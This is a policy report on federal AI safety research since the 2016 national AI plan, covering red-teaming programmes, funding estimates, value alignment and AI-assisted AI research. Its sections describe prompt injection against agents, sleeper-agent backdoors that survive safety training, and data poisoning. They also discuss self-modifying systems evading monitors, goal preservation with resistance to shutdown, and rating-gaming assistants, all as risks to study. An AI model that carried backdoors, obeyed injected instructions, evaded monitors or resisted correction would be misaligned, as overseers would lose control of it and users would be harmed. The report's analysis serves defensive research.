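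DARPA has since accepted much of the criticism. It acknowledges in *SABER* that attacks on military AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA is trying to fill this gap with its SABER program, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. It plans to create a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it conduct realistic exercises attacking autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft of kinds that the military could deploy within one to three years.

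DARPA planned SABER as a 24-month programme, according to its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Proposals were due in May 2025, so the full 24 months cannot end before mid-2027.

A lack of demonstrated attacks is weak evidence of safety when hardly anyone has looked for them under realistic conditions. DARPA concluded that the risks on the battlefield were largely unknown. Attacks also tend to get easier, and DARPA noted in its summary of GARD that newer ones needed less and less knowledge of the target. Defences take years to develop, so agencies that wait for the first serious attack will start too late.

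CSET was right that a defence against invisible changes to pixels should not be the main measure of security. But artificial attacks are still useful as a minimum test, because a defence that fails against a simple laboratory attack is unlikely to stop a determined enemy. Public money is probably best spent on research into both artificial and realistic attacks, and before SABER the realistic ones were clearly more neglected.

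### Language models and agents

The objection is weaker for language models because anyone can type a message to a public chatbot, so a researcher has much the same access as a real attacker. People regularly find wordings that get around a model's safeguards, and a defence that blocks one wording may not block another.

Agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending email or running programs, add another danger. They read web pages and documents written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. A person would be suspicious of an invoice that contained the sentence "forward this inbox", but an agent may treat it as an order from its user. The damage can be much greater than that from a wrong label, because the agent can act on the instruction.

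Trojans are harder to handle in language models too. Reese and colleagues review an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave well until a cue appeared, such as a change in the year mentioned in the prompt. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour further. Another experiment in the review found that poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training data could have effects that survived later safety training.

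TrojAI's methods are not ready for the leading models. The largest model in its tests had 9 billion parameters, and the programme did not test advanced reasoning models or agents. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, so a detector has no fixed phrase to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues judge traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. The perfect scores of 2024 came from small tests with fixed phrases.

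Interpretability may eventually help. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers trained simple probes to detect an active trojan from a language model's internal activity. The probes were almost perfect when the hidden response came immediately after the trigger, with an average AUC of 0.998, but scored 0.865 when it could come later. However, the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probes, which a defender usually doesn't have.

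For now, Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection: careful choice of data, checks on where a model came from, filters while the model runs, and continuous monitoring. This is sensible because no single safeguard is enough. It also helps to limit what an agent can do, since an agent with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever instructions it reads.

The government has also returned to the research problem. In June 2026, DARPA (2026) described AI Forge, a programme on interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness against attack, three priorities from the 2025 AI Action Plan. DARPA wants to do the early, risky research and then give leading AI companies a practical way to invest in it. The 2016 task force assumed that companies would neglect such work, and AI Forge will test whether public funding can lead them to take it up.

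## What came of the call for value alignment?

The last of Strategy 4's five aims is long-term safety and value alignment. It concerns AI systems that might one day rewrite their own software. The task force gave it two sentences and four research topics. Federal programmes took up parts of these topics, but donors, university centres and AI companies did the best-known work. Companies now train their models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which resembles one of the four topics but solves a narrower problem. The danger that prompted the aim looks much closer than it did in 2016, because AI systems now do a large share of the work of building new ones.

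### What the task force asked for

The starting point was "recursive self-improvement", the term NITRD's task force used for AI software that makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers making them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The task force's definition does not require superhuman ability or an intelligence explosion.

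Even modest self-modification undermines testing. If engineers test a program in March and the program replaces half of its own code in April, the March results describe software that no longer exists. The task force asked for four kinds of research to deal with this:

- **Self-monitoring architectures** check that a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals.
- **Confinement strategies** prevent the release of a system while people are evaluating it.
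- **Value learning** lets a system infer its users' values, goals or intentions.
- **Value frameworks** "provably resistant to self-modification" keep a system's goals the same when its code changes.

### Self-monitoring and confinement

For machines that do not rewrite themselves, Dietterich and Horvitz had proposed self-monitoring, in which one part of a system checks the rest. Self-modification makes this harder because a system that can change all its code can also change the monitor. Engineers can put the monitor out of the system's reach, but then the monitor stays the same while the system becomes more capable. The monitor may eventually miss problems it would once have caught.

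The monitor also needs a standard to check against. The task force chose the designers' original goals, which Strategy 4 describes as difficult to translate into computer instructions. If the designers write the goal down wrongly, the monitor will approve the wrong behaviour. A monitor that checks only behaviour can also miss a bad goal that has so far produced good actions. For example, an assistant that aims for high ratings will act just like one that aims to help, until it finds a way to get high ratings without helping.

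Confinement means limiting what a system can reach while people study it. Russell and colleagues wrote of building "containers" for AI systems and considered this an unusual security problem because defenders must guard against the system inside as well as attackers outside. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw confinement as a medium-term measure and preferred value learning and AI designs modelled on the human mind for the long term.

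The main difficulty is that a completely isolated system is useless. Evaluators have to see its answers, and once they act on an answer, the system has affected the outside world. Russell and colleagues thought that a container for every kind of AI might be prohibitively difficult to build, and suggested designing each system and its container together. The task force wanted confinement only during evaluation. That gives evaluators time, but it does not help if they wrongly conclude that a system is safe and it is released.

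### Learning values from choices

Value learning is a response to the problem that people cannot write down everything they care about. Russell and colleagues use the law as an example. Nobody knows how to turn an entire body of law into a formula, and a literal version would work badly anyway, because lawmakers expect people to apply the law flexibly.

A system might instead infer people's values from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and the system learns how to behave. In **inverse reinforcement learning**, which Russell proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000, the system observes behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. If a driver always slows down near schools, the system might conclude that the driver values children's safety more than saving a minute.

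A choice between two options is the simplest case. Suppose a user chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is how much more the user values A. If d is 1, the user chooses A 73% of the time. If d is −1, the user values B more and chooses A only 27% of the time. The formula therefore describes someone who usually picks the better option but sometimes slips.

The system starts with two equally likely hypotheses, d = 1 and d = −1. When the user chooses A, the system weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the choice:

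0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

The probability that the user prefers A rises from 50% to 73%. After a second choice of A it rises to 88%:

0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88

Each choice of A multiplies the odds that d = 1 by about 2.7, and each choice of B divides them by the same factor. Inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to long sequences of actions, with many possible sets of values instead of two.

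Random slips do little lasting harm, because the formula allows for them and they tend to cancel out. A steady bias is much worse. Suppose the user values B more, with d = −1, but chooses A 60 times out of 100 because an app always shows A first and in brighter colours. A is ahead by 20 choices, so the system calculates odds of nearly 500 million to one that the user prefers A. More data of the same kind would push the odds further towards the wrong answer.

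The designers could add a term for the bias, b, so that the probability depends on d + b. A bias of 1.4 explains the user's behaviour, since −1 + 1.4 = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of choosing A. But a user with d = 0.4 and no bias would behave the same way. The designers can infer only the sum of d and b from these choices, so they can't separate a person's values from the person's mistakes, however many choices they observe.

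The designers can test for this bias by giving B the favoured position instead. The biased user will then choose A only 8% of the time, while the unbiased user will still choose it 60% of the time. This test works only for biases the designers have thought of.

Manipulation is harder to deal with because the system itself can create the bias. A system that earns rewards when people accept its suggestions, and also controls the screen, can make a suggestion difficult to refuse and then count each acceptance as evidence that people value what it suggested. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an extreme case in which a machine whose goal is to satisfy human preferences modifies people's brains so that their desires are easy to satisfy.

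### Goals that survive rewriting

Even a system that has learned the right values might lose them when it rewrites itself. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would have a reason to avoid this, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions share it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on how the system evaluates the future. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point per clean room and expects to clean ten rooms, but could rewrite its goal to earn a million points for standing still. If it evaluates that future by its current goal, standing still is worth nothing, so it leaves the goal alone. If it uses the new goal, standing still is worth a million points, so it makes the change. They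 concluded that a system's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the system anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current goal.

Many learning systems do not meet these conditions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), "model-free" systems, which learn what to do without predicting what will happen, do not evaluate future scenarios by their current goals. Omohundro's argument also fails if the goal favours a modification, which, according to the review, is a particular risk when a system has learned its goal. So value learning, the task force's third topic, could make the fourth harder to achieve.

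Small errors can accumulate too. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analysed systems that do not always find the best action, and concluded that their alignment can deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves. Incomplete knowledge of the world did not have this effect. If some measure of alignment fell by 1% with each modification, for example, 37% of it would remain after 100 modifications and less than 1% after 500.

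These results make the task force's word "provably" look very ambitious, even apart from the logical obstacle that Russell and colleagues had pointed out. A system that protects its goal could also be dangerous, because it would protect a wrong goal just as well. It would also have reason to avoid being switched off or altered, which is why Russell and colleagues wanted research on systems that accept correction. A good framework would therefore stop the system from changing its goal but still let people change it, a distinction that Strategy 4 does not make.

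### The federal record

The main federal programmes on AI safety match the four topics only in part:

| Topic | Closest federal programmes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | DARPA's Assured Autonomy, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Unfamiliar inputs and unexpected behaviour, rather than changed goals |
| Confinement | DARPA's AI Forge | Control of AI systems in general, from 2026 |
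| Value learning | DARPA's ASIST and In the Moment | Inferring what people intend, and matching their decisions |
| Goals that survive rewriting | None of these | – |

DARPA came closest to answering the call on value learning. Its ASIST programme, which began in 2019, aimed to build software that could infer what human teammates knew and intended. Researchers tested it on simulated rescue missions in the video game Minecraft. Another programme, In the Moment, which DARPA announced in 2022, deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which casualties to treat first when there are too few medics. Its researchers try to measure what shapes the decisions of trusted experts, and to find out whether people are more willing to rely on software that decides in a similar way. This is fairly direct work on value alignment, but it covers a narrow military task and does not involve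 systems that modify themselves.

Individual grants are harder to trace. NSF makes thousands of awards a year, many under broad headings such as robotics or machine learning, and a grant for teaching robots by demonstration could support value learning without using the term. Agencies did not have to report on this aim, so none had to keep a list of such grants. The government therefore funded at least what the programmes show, and it could have made a small grant even on the fourth topic.

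### Donors, universities and companies

Much of the early research in this small field began before the federal plan and had other sources of support. Russell and colleagues cited several reports on value learning and self-modifying systems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that relies on donations. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the article with Russell, held a research fellowship on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the university closed in 2024. In August 2016, two months before the plan came out, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with Open Philanthropy as a major funder. Everitt and colleagues, at the Australian National University, had published their result on self-modification that May.

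The most influential method came from company laboratories. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and the robot learned the movement from about 900 of these choices. Two of the researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the task force cited.

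OpenAI later used the same approach to train language models, including the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the method is known, has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula is the one in the example above, with d as the difference between the two scores.
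3. The developers train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

This is a form of value learning, because the system infers what a good answer is from people's choices rather than from a definition written by its developers. But the task force wanted systems to infer the values, goals or intentions of their users. The people who compare answers are often paid raters following a company's instructions, and they judge individual answers rather than express what they want from the conversation or from life. A user who asks for help with a business plan may need to hear that the plan is bad, while a rater may prefer the more encouraging answer.

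The method has the same weakness as the example. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model can learn to score confidence highly, and the third step then trains the language model to sound confident even when it is wrong. Raters also cannot reward qualities they are unable to check, such as the absence of subtle faults in a long program. The method also does not prove that a model's goals will stay the same if people modify the model or it modifies itself.

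Human feedback made chatbots much more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to develop it. The plan's premise about public goods fits the theory of self-modifying systems better, because companies had no product that the theory would improve.

### Was 2016 too early?

Officials in 2016 had reasons to put these questions aside. The policy report released with the plan predicted that general AI was at least decades away and concluded that fears about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), he thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had directed the national security team to worry more about nearer-term security. Many experts were sceptical too. Russell and colleagues quote a 2008–09 expert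 panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion".

The same panel still wanted more research, including work to better define an intelligence explosion. Russell and colleagues compared such research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. They also warned against confident predictions. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

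The insurance argument compares the cost of research with the expected loss it could prevent. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, so $10 million of research would pay for itself by removing just one-thousandth of the risk. But research done so early might not remove even that much. Insurance pays a known sum after a fire, while the benefit of this research was uncertain because nobody in 2016 knew what advanced AI would look like. Much of the theory described ideal agents that perfectly pursue an explicit goal. Its results may not apply to large language models, which have no such goal written into their code.

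The task force had to focus on "areas that industry is unlikely to address", and self-modifying software was clearly one of them, since no company in 2016 was selling it. If the government had left out every question without a commercial use, it would have ignored the part of AI safety with the strongest case for public money.

On balance, including the aim was right. It took up two sentences and had no budget, so it took nothing away from work on more immediate problems, and ten years turned out to be a short time to prepare. Supporters were less successful at predicting which research would be useful. Learning from people's choices became a standard part of training, but proofs about stable goals have had little visible influence on how companies build models.

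### Self-improvement in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and the company writes, "We are not there yet". The task force required less, only that software rather than human programmers make substantial changes. AI development has moved a long way toward meeting that condition. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. However, people still directed the work, and the increase in code does not imply an equal increase in progress.

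METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

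The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the causes simply add together, Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, and AI is responsible for about 0.8 of the extra year.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to grade. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster,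 so outsiders cannot check it.

The result matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the policy's threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic can meet it by observing such progress or by expecting it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier, in July, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models at that time was low. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the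 threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

Commentators disagree about what comes next. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while Salvaggio still calls self-improvement of this kind a speculative concept. A doubling in pace is compatible with both views. The pace will continue to rise if better models keep speeding up the research that produces the next ones, but it will level off if progress comes to depend on something that AI cannot speed up, such as the supply of chips or experiments that take months to run. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

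## How much money followed?

Federal agencies estimated their AI research funding at about $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025. The 2016 plan reported $1.1 billion for 2015, but the two figures count different things. The government publishes no total for Strategy 4. Judging by the programmes that can be traced, it probably received roughly 1–3% of federal AI research money in fiscal 2024, or about $37 million to $123 million.

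### Total federal spending on AI research

The $1.1 billion in the plan covered unclassified research on "AI-related technologies". Regular accounting began only in 2019, after an executive order required agencies to report AI spending in a standard way. NITRD created a budget category for AI and divided the money into core AI and the crosscut. Core AI is research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. The crosscut is the AI portion of research in other categories, such as robotics or data management.

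The first official total, $973.5 million requested for fiscal 2020, left out defence. Defence agencies did not release details of their AI budgets, but Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, put their AI spending at nearly $1 billion (Federal Budget IQ, 2019). The total may therefore have missed about half of the money. DARPA alone had announced a multi-year, $2 billion initiative called AI Next (AIwire, 2019).

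These are the main figures since then, with core AI and the crosscut added together:

| Fiscal year | AI research ($ million) | Stage | Direct defence AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5 | Request | Left out |
| 2020 | 1,426.0 | Actual | Left out |
| 2021 | 1,534.4 | Enacted | Left out |
| 2022 | 1,670.2 | Request | Left out |
| 2022 | 2,914.1 | Actual | Included |
| 2023 | 3,121.9 | Actual | Included |
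| 2024 | 3,911.3 | Actual | Included |
| 2025 | 4,191.3 | Estimate | Included |
| 2026 | 2,822.8 | Request | Included |

The first four rows come from NITRD (2021) and earlier reports, and the last three from the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026).

Most of the jump in 2022 came from a change in what was counted. NITRD began to include direct defence spending on AI, and DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department had $660 million of core AI research that year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) figure for AI research rose by a similar amount, from $352.2 million requested for fiscal 2022 to $1,071.9 million reported for fiscal 2023. Over the same period, the share of its data research that NIH classed as AI rose from about 10% to about 30%. Some of that may be real growth, but a tripling within a year or so suggests that NIH also started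 counting more of its existing work as AI.

Agencies also revise their figures long after the fiscal year ends. In November 2024, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) reported enacted AI funding of $2,977.5 million for fiscal 2024. By May 2026, the figure for the same year was $3,911.3 million, nearly a third higher. The Department of Veterans Affairs' figure rose from $10 million to $47 million. Supplemental funds in the later total account for only a small part of the increase.

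Revisions of this kind can make a political promise easier to keep. The first Trump administration promised to double nondefence AI research by fiscal 2022. It measured the increase from the $973.5 million request, according to AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020). Actual funding for the baseline year was 46% above the request, so almost half of the promised increase was already in place.

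The 2015 figure cannot meaningfully be joined to this series. Comparing it with the first request for 2020 would show a fall of 12% at a time when interest in AI was growing quickly, while comparing it with the estimate for 2025 would show almost a fourfold rise. The figures also cover different research. The 2015 figure excluded classified research, and the early NITRD totals excluded direct defence AI research, classified or not. NITRD warns on its *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* that its AI figures are comparable only with each other.

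Even a clean series of spending figures would not show what the plan achieved, because spending was already rising before 2016. OECD economists measured the AI content of research funded by 13 agencies in eight countries, and the total grew from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank.

### Why Strategy 4 has no total

NITRD's tables divide AI R&D funding by agency and by technical category, such as AI, robotics or cyber security. None of these categories matches Strategy 4, although NITRD writes that its accounting "aligns AI R&D investments with the key strategies" of the 2019 update.

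The National Science and Technology Council lists "security and resilience of AI systems", which covers interpretability, control and protection against attack, as one of six focus areas within core AI. It gives no amount for any of the six. Other Strategy 4 work is in different categories. Research on assured autonomy, for instance, comes under networked physical systems, and protecting AI from attack can come under either AI or cyber security.

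The federal AI total leaves out some of the money for DARPA's GARD programme, one of the best-known federal programmes on AI security. DARPA paid for GARD, which covers defending AI against deception, partly from core AI funding and partly from funding for large-scale data research, and it reports none of its data research as AI.

Reports on the plan's progress do not fill the gap. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* describes what agencies did under each strategy. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it covers 23 agencies and calls its entries "highlights" that offer "a glimpse" of federal work. A selection of successes can show that agencies did something under Strategy 4, but not how much they did or what they neglected, and an agency had no reason to submit a programme that had failed.

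The 2023 update includes a section on evaluating how agencies carry out the plan. But the November 2024 budget supplement still reported funding by technical category and listed programmes by priority in a separate appendix, which makes it hard to match funding to priorities.

Agencies could fix this by recording which strategy each award serves. Some awards would be hard to classify. For example, NSF's institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography does both safety and weather research, and two officials might reasonably split its budget differently. A rough label on every award would still be better than none, and the OECD study suggests that researchers could do much of the sorting afterwards by analysing project descriptions.

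### What the programmes cost

The traceable amounts are a mix of announcements, appropriations and awards. NITRD's figures are also easy to misread, because "actual" in its tables means the final budget authority for the year, which can differ from what agencies later committed.

| Programme | Funder | Start | Traceable amount | Kind of money | Where the amount appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
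| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2017 | No separate figure | – | NITRD left out direct defence AI spending until fiscal 2021 |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2017 | Part of a $32.8 million fall in core AI | Requested change for fiscal 2025 | National Science and Technology Council |
| GARD | DARPA | 2019 | Part of the same fall, and of a $21.0 million fall in data research | Requested change for fiscal 2025 | National Science and Technology Council |
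| TrojAI | IARPA | 2020 | No separate figure | – | NITRD's tables have no row for IARPA |
| SAILS | IARPA | 2019 | No separate figure | – | NITRD's tables have no row for IARPA |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and Open Philanthropy | 2023 | About $20 million, with $10.9 million in the first awards | Announced, then awarded | NSF's announcements |
| Institute for trustworthy AI in weather and climate | NSF | 2020 | $5.2 million in fiscal 2020 and $3.2 million in fiscal 2021 | Budget authority | NITRD |
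| Institute for trustworthy AI in law and society | NSF and NIST | 2023 | $20 million over five years | Announced | NSF's announcement |
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI and CAISSI | NIST | 2023 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 | Appropriated | Congress's spending agreement |

For fiscal 2025, DARPA requested $32.8 million less for core AI than it had the year before. The National Science and Technology Council put this down to the end of five programmes: GARD and Assured Autonomy (both in the table), ASIST (on software that infers what its human teammates intend), one on certifying software and one on common-sense reasoning. It linked a further $21.0 million fall in data research to the same programmes except Assured Autonomy. Together the falls give a rough idea of what all five cost in their last year. They may understate the programmes' cost, since new programmes could have offset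 part of the saving and spending on a programme has usually passed its peak by the last year.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the clearest case of federal money for Strategy 4, though Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, paid for part of it. The foundation evidently expected the government agency to fund too little safety research without its contribution.

### An estimate for fiscal 2024

Fiscal 2024 is the best year for an estimate because the AI Safety Institute had its first appropriation, DARPA's programmes were still running, and agencies have since reported their final budgets. The low figures include only work that clearly belongs to Strategy 4, and the high figures add anything else in the same budget line that might belong to it.

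| Source of money | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA programmes that were ending | 18 | 54 |
| NIST | 10 | 52 |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 5 | 10 |
| NSF's institutes for trustworthy AI | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 37 | 123 |
| Share of all federal AI research | 0.9% | 3.1% |

DARPA's high figure is the full $53.8 million fall in its two budget lines. Its low figure includes only the shares for GARD and Assured Autonomy, assuming that each line's fall was spread evenly over the programmes behind it. NIST's low figure is the appropriation for the AI Safety Institute, and its high figure is the funding for all of its AI research, including work that has little to do with safety. The low estimate includes half of a year's money for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, to allow for Open Philanthropy's contribution and the uneven timing of awards.

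The estimate could be too low because it includes none of IARPA's spending on TrojAI and SAILS and no individual NSF grants. Adding just 1% of NSF's AI research funding would raise it by $8 million. Cyber security is the largest uncertainty. Agencies reported $151.1 million of AI-related work in that category, much of it probably on using AI to protect other systems. If half of that money went to protecting AI itself, the high estimate would rise to about $199 million, or 5% of the total.

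Other choices about what to count would lower the share. The high estimate includes DARPA's work on common sense and all of NIST's benchmarks, which few people would call safety research. It also includes some DARPA money that is not part of the AI total, such as funding for GARD, so the two figures used to calculate the share don't cover quite the same spending.

The share also depends on what is counted in the total. NIH accounts for about a third of all reported AI research, mostly through AI used in biomedical work. Excluding NIH raises the range to 1.4–4.7% for the same safety spending. A firmer estimate would require going through DARPA's detailed budget justifications and NSF's individual awards year by year.

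The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, requested an additional $30 million for fiscal 2025 to start building computing facilities where teams could attack and defend leading AI systems. The tests would cover new uses that affect safety in areas such as critical infrastructure and physical security. The agency's core AI budget was $60.0 million in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $79.9 million in fiscal 2025. If the testing went ahead as planned, it could cost more than GARD and Assured Autonomy did in their last year.

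### Money authorised but not appropriated

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress authorised about $6.3 billion for AI research and related work at three agencies over fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The core AI budgets that the agencies later reported were often much smaller:

| Agency | Authorised, 2021–2025 ($ million) | Core AI reported, 2021–2025 ($ million) | Reported as share of authorised |
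|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 4,796 | 2,472 | 52% |
| Department of Energy | 1,150 | 1,108 | 96% |
| NIST | 391 | 166 | 43% |

The comparison is approximate because the act's activities do not exactly match NITRD's category. The Energy Department's figure leaves out nuclear security. NSF comes closer to its authorised amount if its crosscut is included, but even in fiscal 2025 its AI research came to $890 million, below the $1,055 million the act had authorised.

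NIST's shortfall matters most for Strategy 4, since NIST develops the tests and standards that assurance depends on. For fiscal 2025, the act authorised $93.7 million. President Biden requested $84.8 million for core AI, about double the previous year's $41.3 million, and NIST received an estimated $47.1 million. That was about 2% of the government's core AI spending, in the year after the government had asked NIST to test the world's most advanced AI models.

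### The requests for 2026 and 2027

The second Trump administration requested just over $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, a third less than the estimate for 2025. NSF's AI research would have fallen from $890 million to $517 million, and DARPA's core AI from $324 million to $242 million. NIST's core AI budget would have stayed almost the same, at $47.8 million. NSF's crosscut, which covers work on the border between AI and fields such as cyber security, would have dropped by more than two thirds, a steeper cut than to its core AI research.

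For fiscal 2027, the administration again proposed deep cuts to the two civilian agencies that matter most to Strategy 4. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that the request would reduce NSF's budget by 55%, or $4.8 billion, and NIST's by $993 million. The Energy Department's science office would lose $1.1 billion, but the request would protect its AI work. These cuts apply to whole agencies, which could protect AI safety work or cut it first.

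Budget requests are a poor predictor of what Congress will do. The 2026 request would have cut NSF's computing research by 57%, but R&D World's figures imply that NSF as a whole still had about $8.7 billion when the 2027 request came out. In July 2026 the House Science Committee called Kratsios, now director of OSTP, to a hearing on the 2027 request. In its charter for the hearing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the committee asks how the proposed budget reflects the research priorities of OSTP, NSF and NIST.

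Money can be slow to arrive even after Congress has approved it. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) presented a timeline on 16 June showing that Congress had passed the fiscal 2026 appropriation but the executive branch was reviewing NIST's spending plan, with three and a half months left in the fiscal year. An agency in that position may struggle to start new research.

### Did industry neglect this research?

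The case for federal money rested on the premise that companies would underinvest in research whose benefits they could not keep to themselves. The National Science and Technology Council still describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". The plan predicted only that some areas would not get "sufficient investment" from companies, so high company spending does not refute the premise. The premise depends on whether companies pay for enough work that others can use.

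#### Companies and donors

Company spending on safety is hard to measure because companies rarely report it separately, and much of it also improves their products. For example, Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022 to build AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Some, but not all, of that money should count as safety research, since the company also used its funds to build a commercial chatbot.

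A team of 100 researchers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year before computing power. A single large company team could therefore cost more than the low estimate for the whole federal government. Several leading companies have safety teams, so their combined spending by 2024 probably exceeded the government's, although nobody can give a reliable ratio.

In value alignment, private donors acted earlier than the government and, as far as the records show, spent more. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to help start the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. The OpenAI grant alone was larger than the total NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

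Company support can also disappear quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. In December it announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers in the same field, about as much as NSF's first awards for safe learning systems. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. A university group with a five-year federal award has more time to pursue an idea that may not work.

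#### What counts of papers can show

Counting safety papers by type of institution is another way to test the premise, but the results are easy to misread. University researchers wrote the *Reluplex* and ReluVal papers on verifying neural networks with money from federal agencies and technology companies. A count by author affiliation would credit both papers to universities and omit their funders.

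Such counts also favour universities because academics publish nearly everything they can, while companies keep some results to themselves. A company that pays for 50 experiments on its own model and publishes two adds only two papers to the count. For the public-goods argument, though, the two published papers matter most, because competitors and regulators cannot learn from the other 48 experiments. A good test of the premise would therefore record who paid, who did the work, and whether outsiders can use the result. A low share of company papers would support the premise only if companies were doing little work or publishing little of it.

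#### For which aims did the premise hold?

The case for publicly funding explainability research was reasonable when DARPA's programme began in 2017, because companies sold few products whose outputs needed explaining. It is weaker now that companies pay for interpretability research to control their own models. Studies of whether explanations help doctors or analysts are still a good use of public money, because a company gains little from showing that a popular kind of explanation, perhaps its own, makes people's decisions worse.

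Companies have good reason to make their products easy to use and to win customers' trust, but less reason to find out when customers trust the products too much. The premise therefore fails for usability but holds for excessive trust, which matters most to safety.

**Verification and validation.** Companies test their models thoroughly before release, but they do too little testing that outsiders can check. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. NIST's centre also keeps its results on American models confidential. A secret test may help the developer fix a model, but other developers and the public cannot use the results, whoever pays for it.

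**Security against attack.** A company that runs a chatbot will pay to stop people from abusing it. The premise that industry won't fund such work holds better for shared tools, such as GARD's test platform and the thousands of models that NIST and its partners built for TrojAI. Any company could use these for free, so none had much reason to pay for them by itself.

**Value alignment.** The plan argued that the government should fund research that industry was unlikely to fund. Companies had a commercial reason to develop training from human feedback, but the argument did apply to theories of how a self-modifying system could keep its goals. By that argument, the government should have spent more on such theories than on anything else in Strategy 4, yet none of the main federal programmes covered them.

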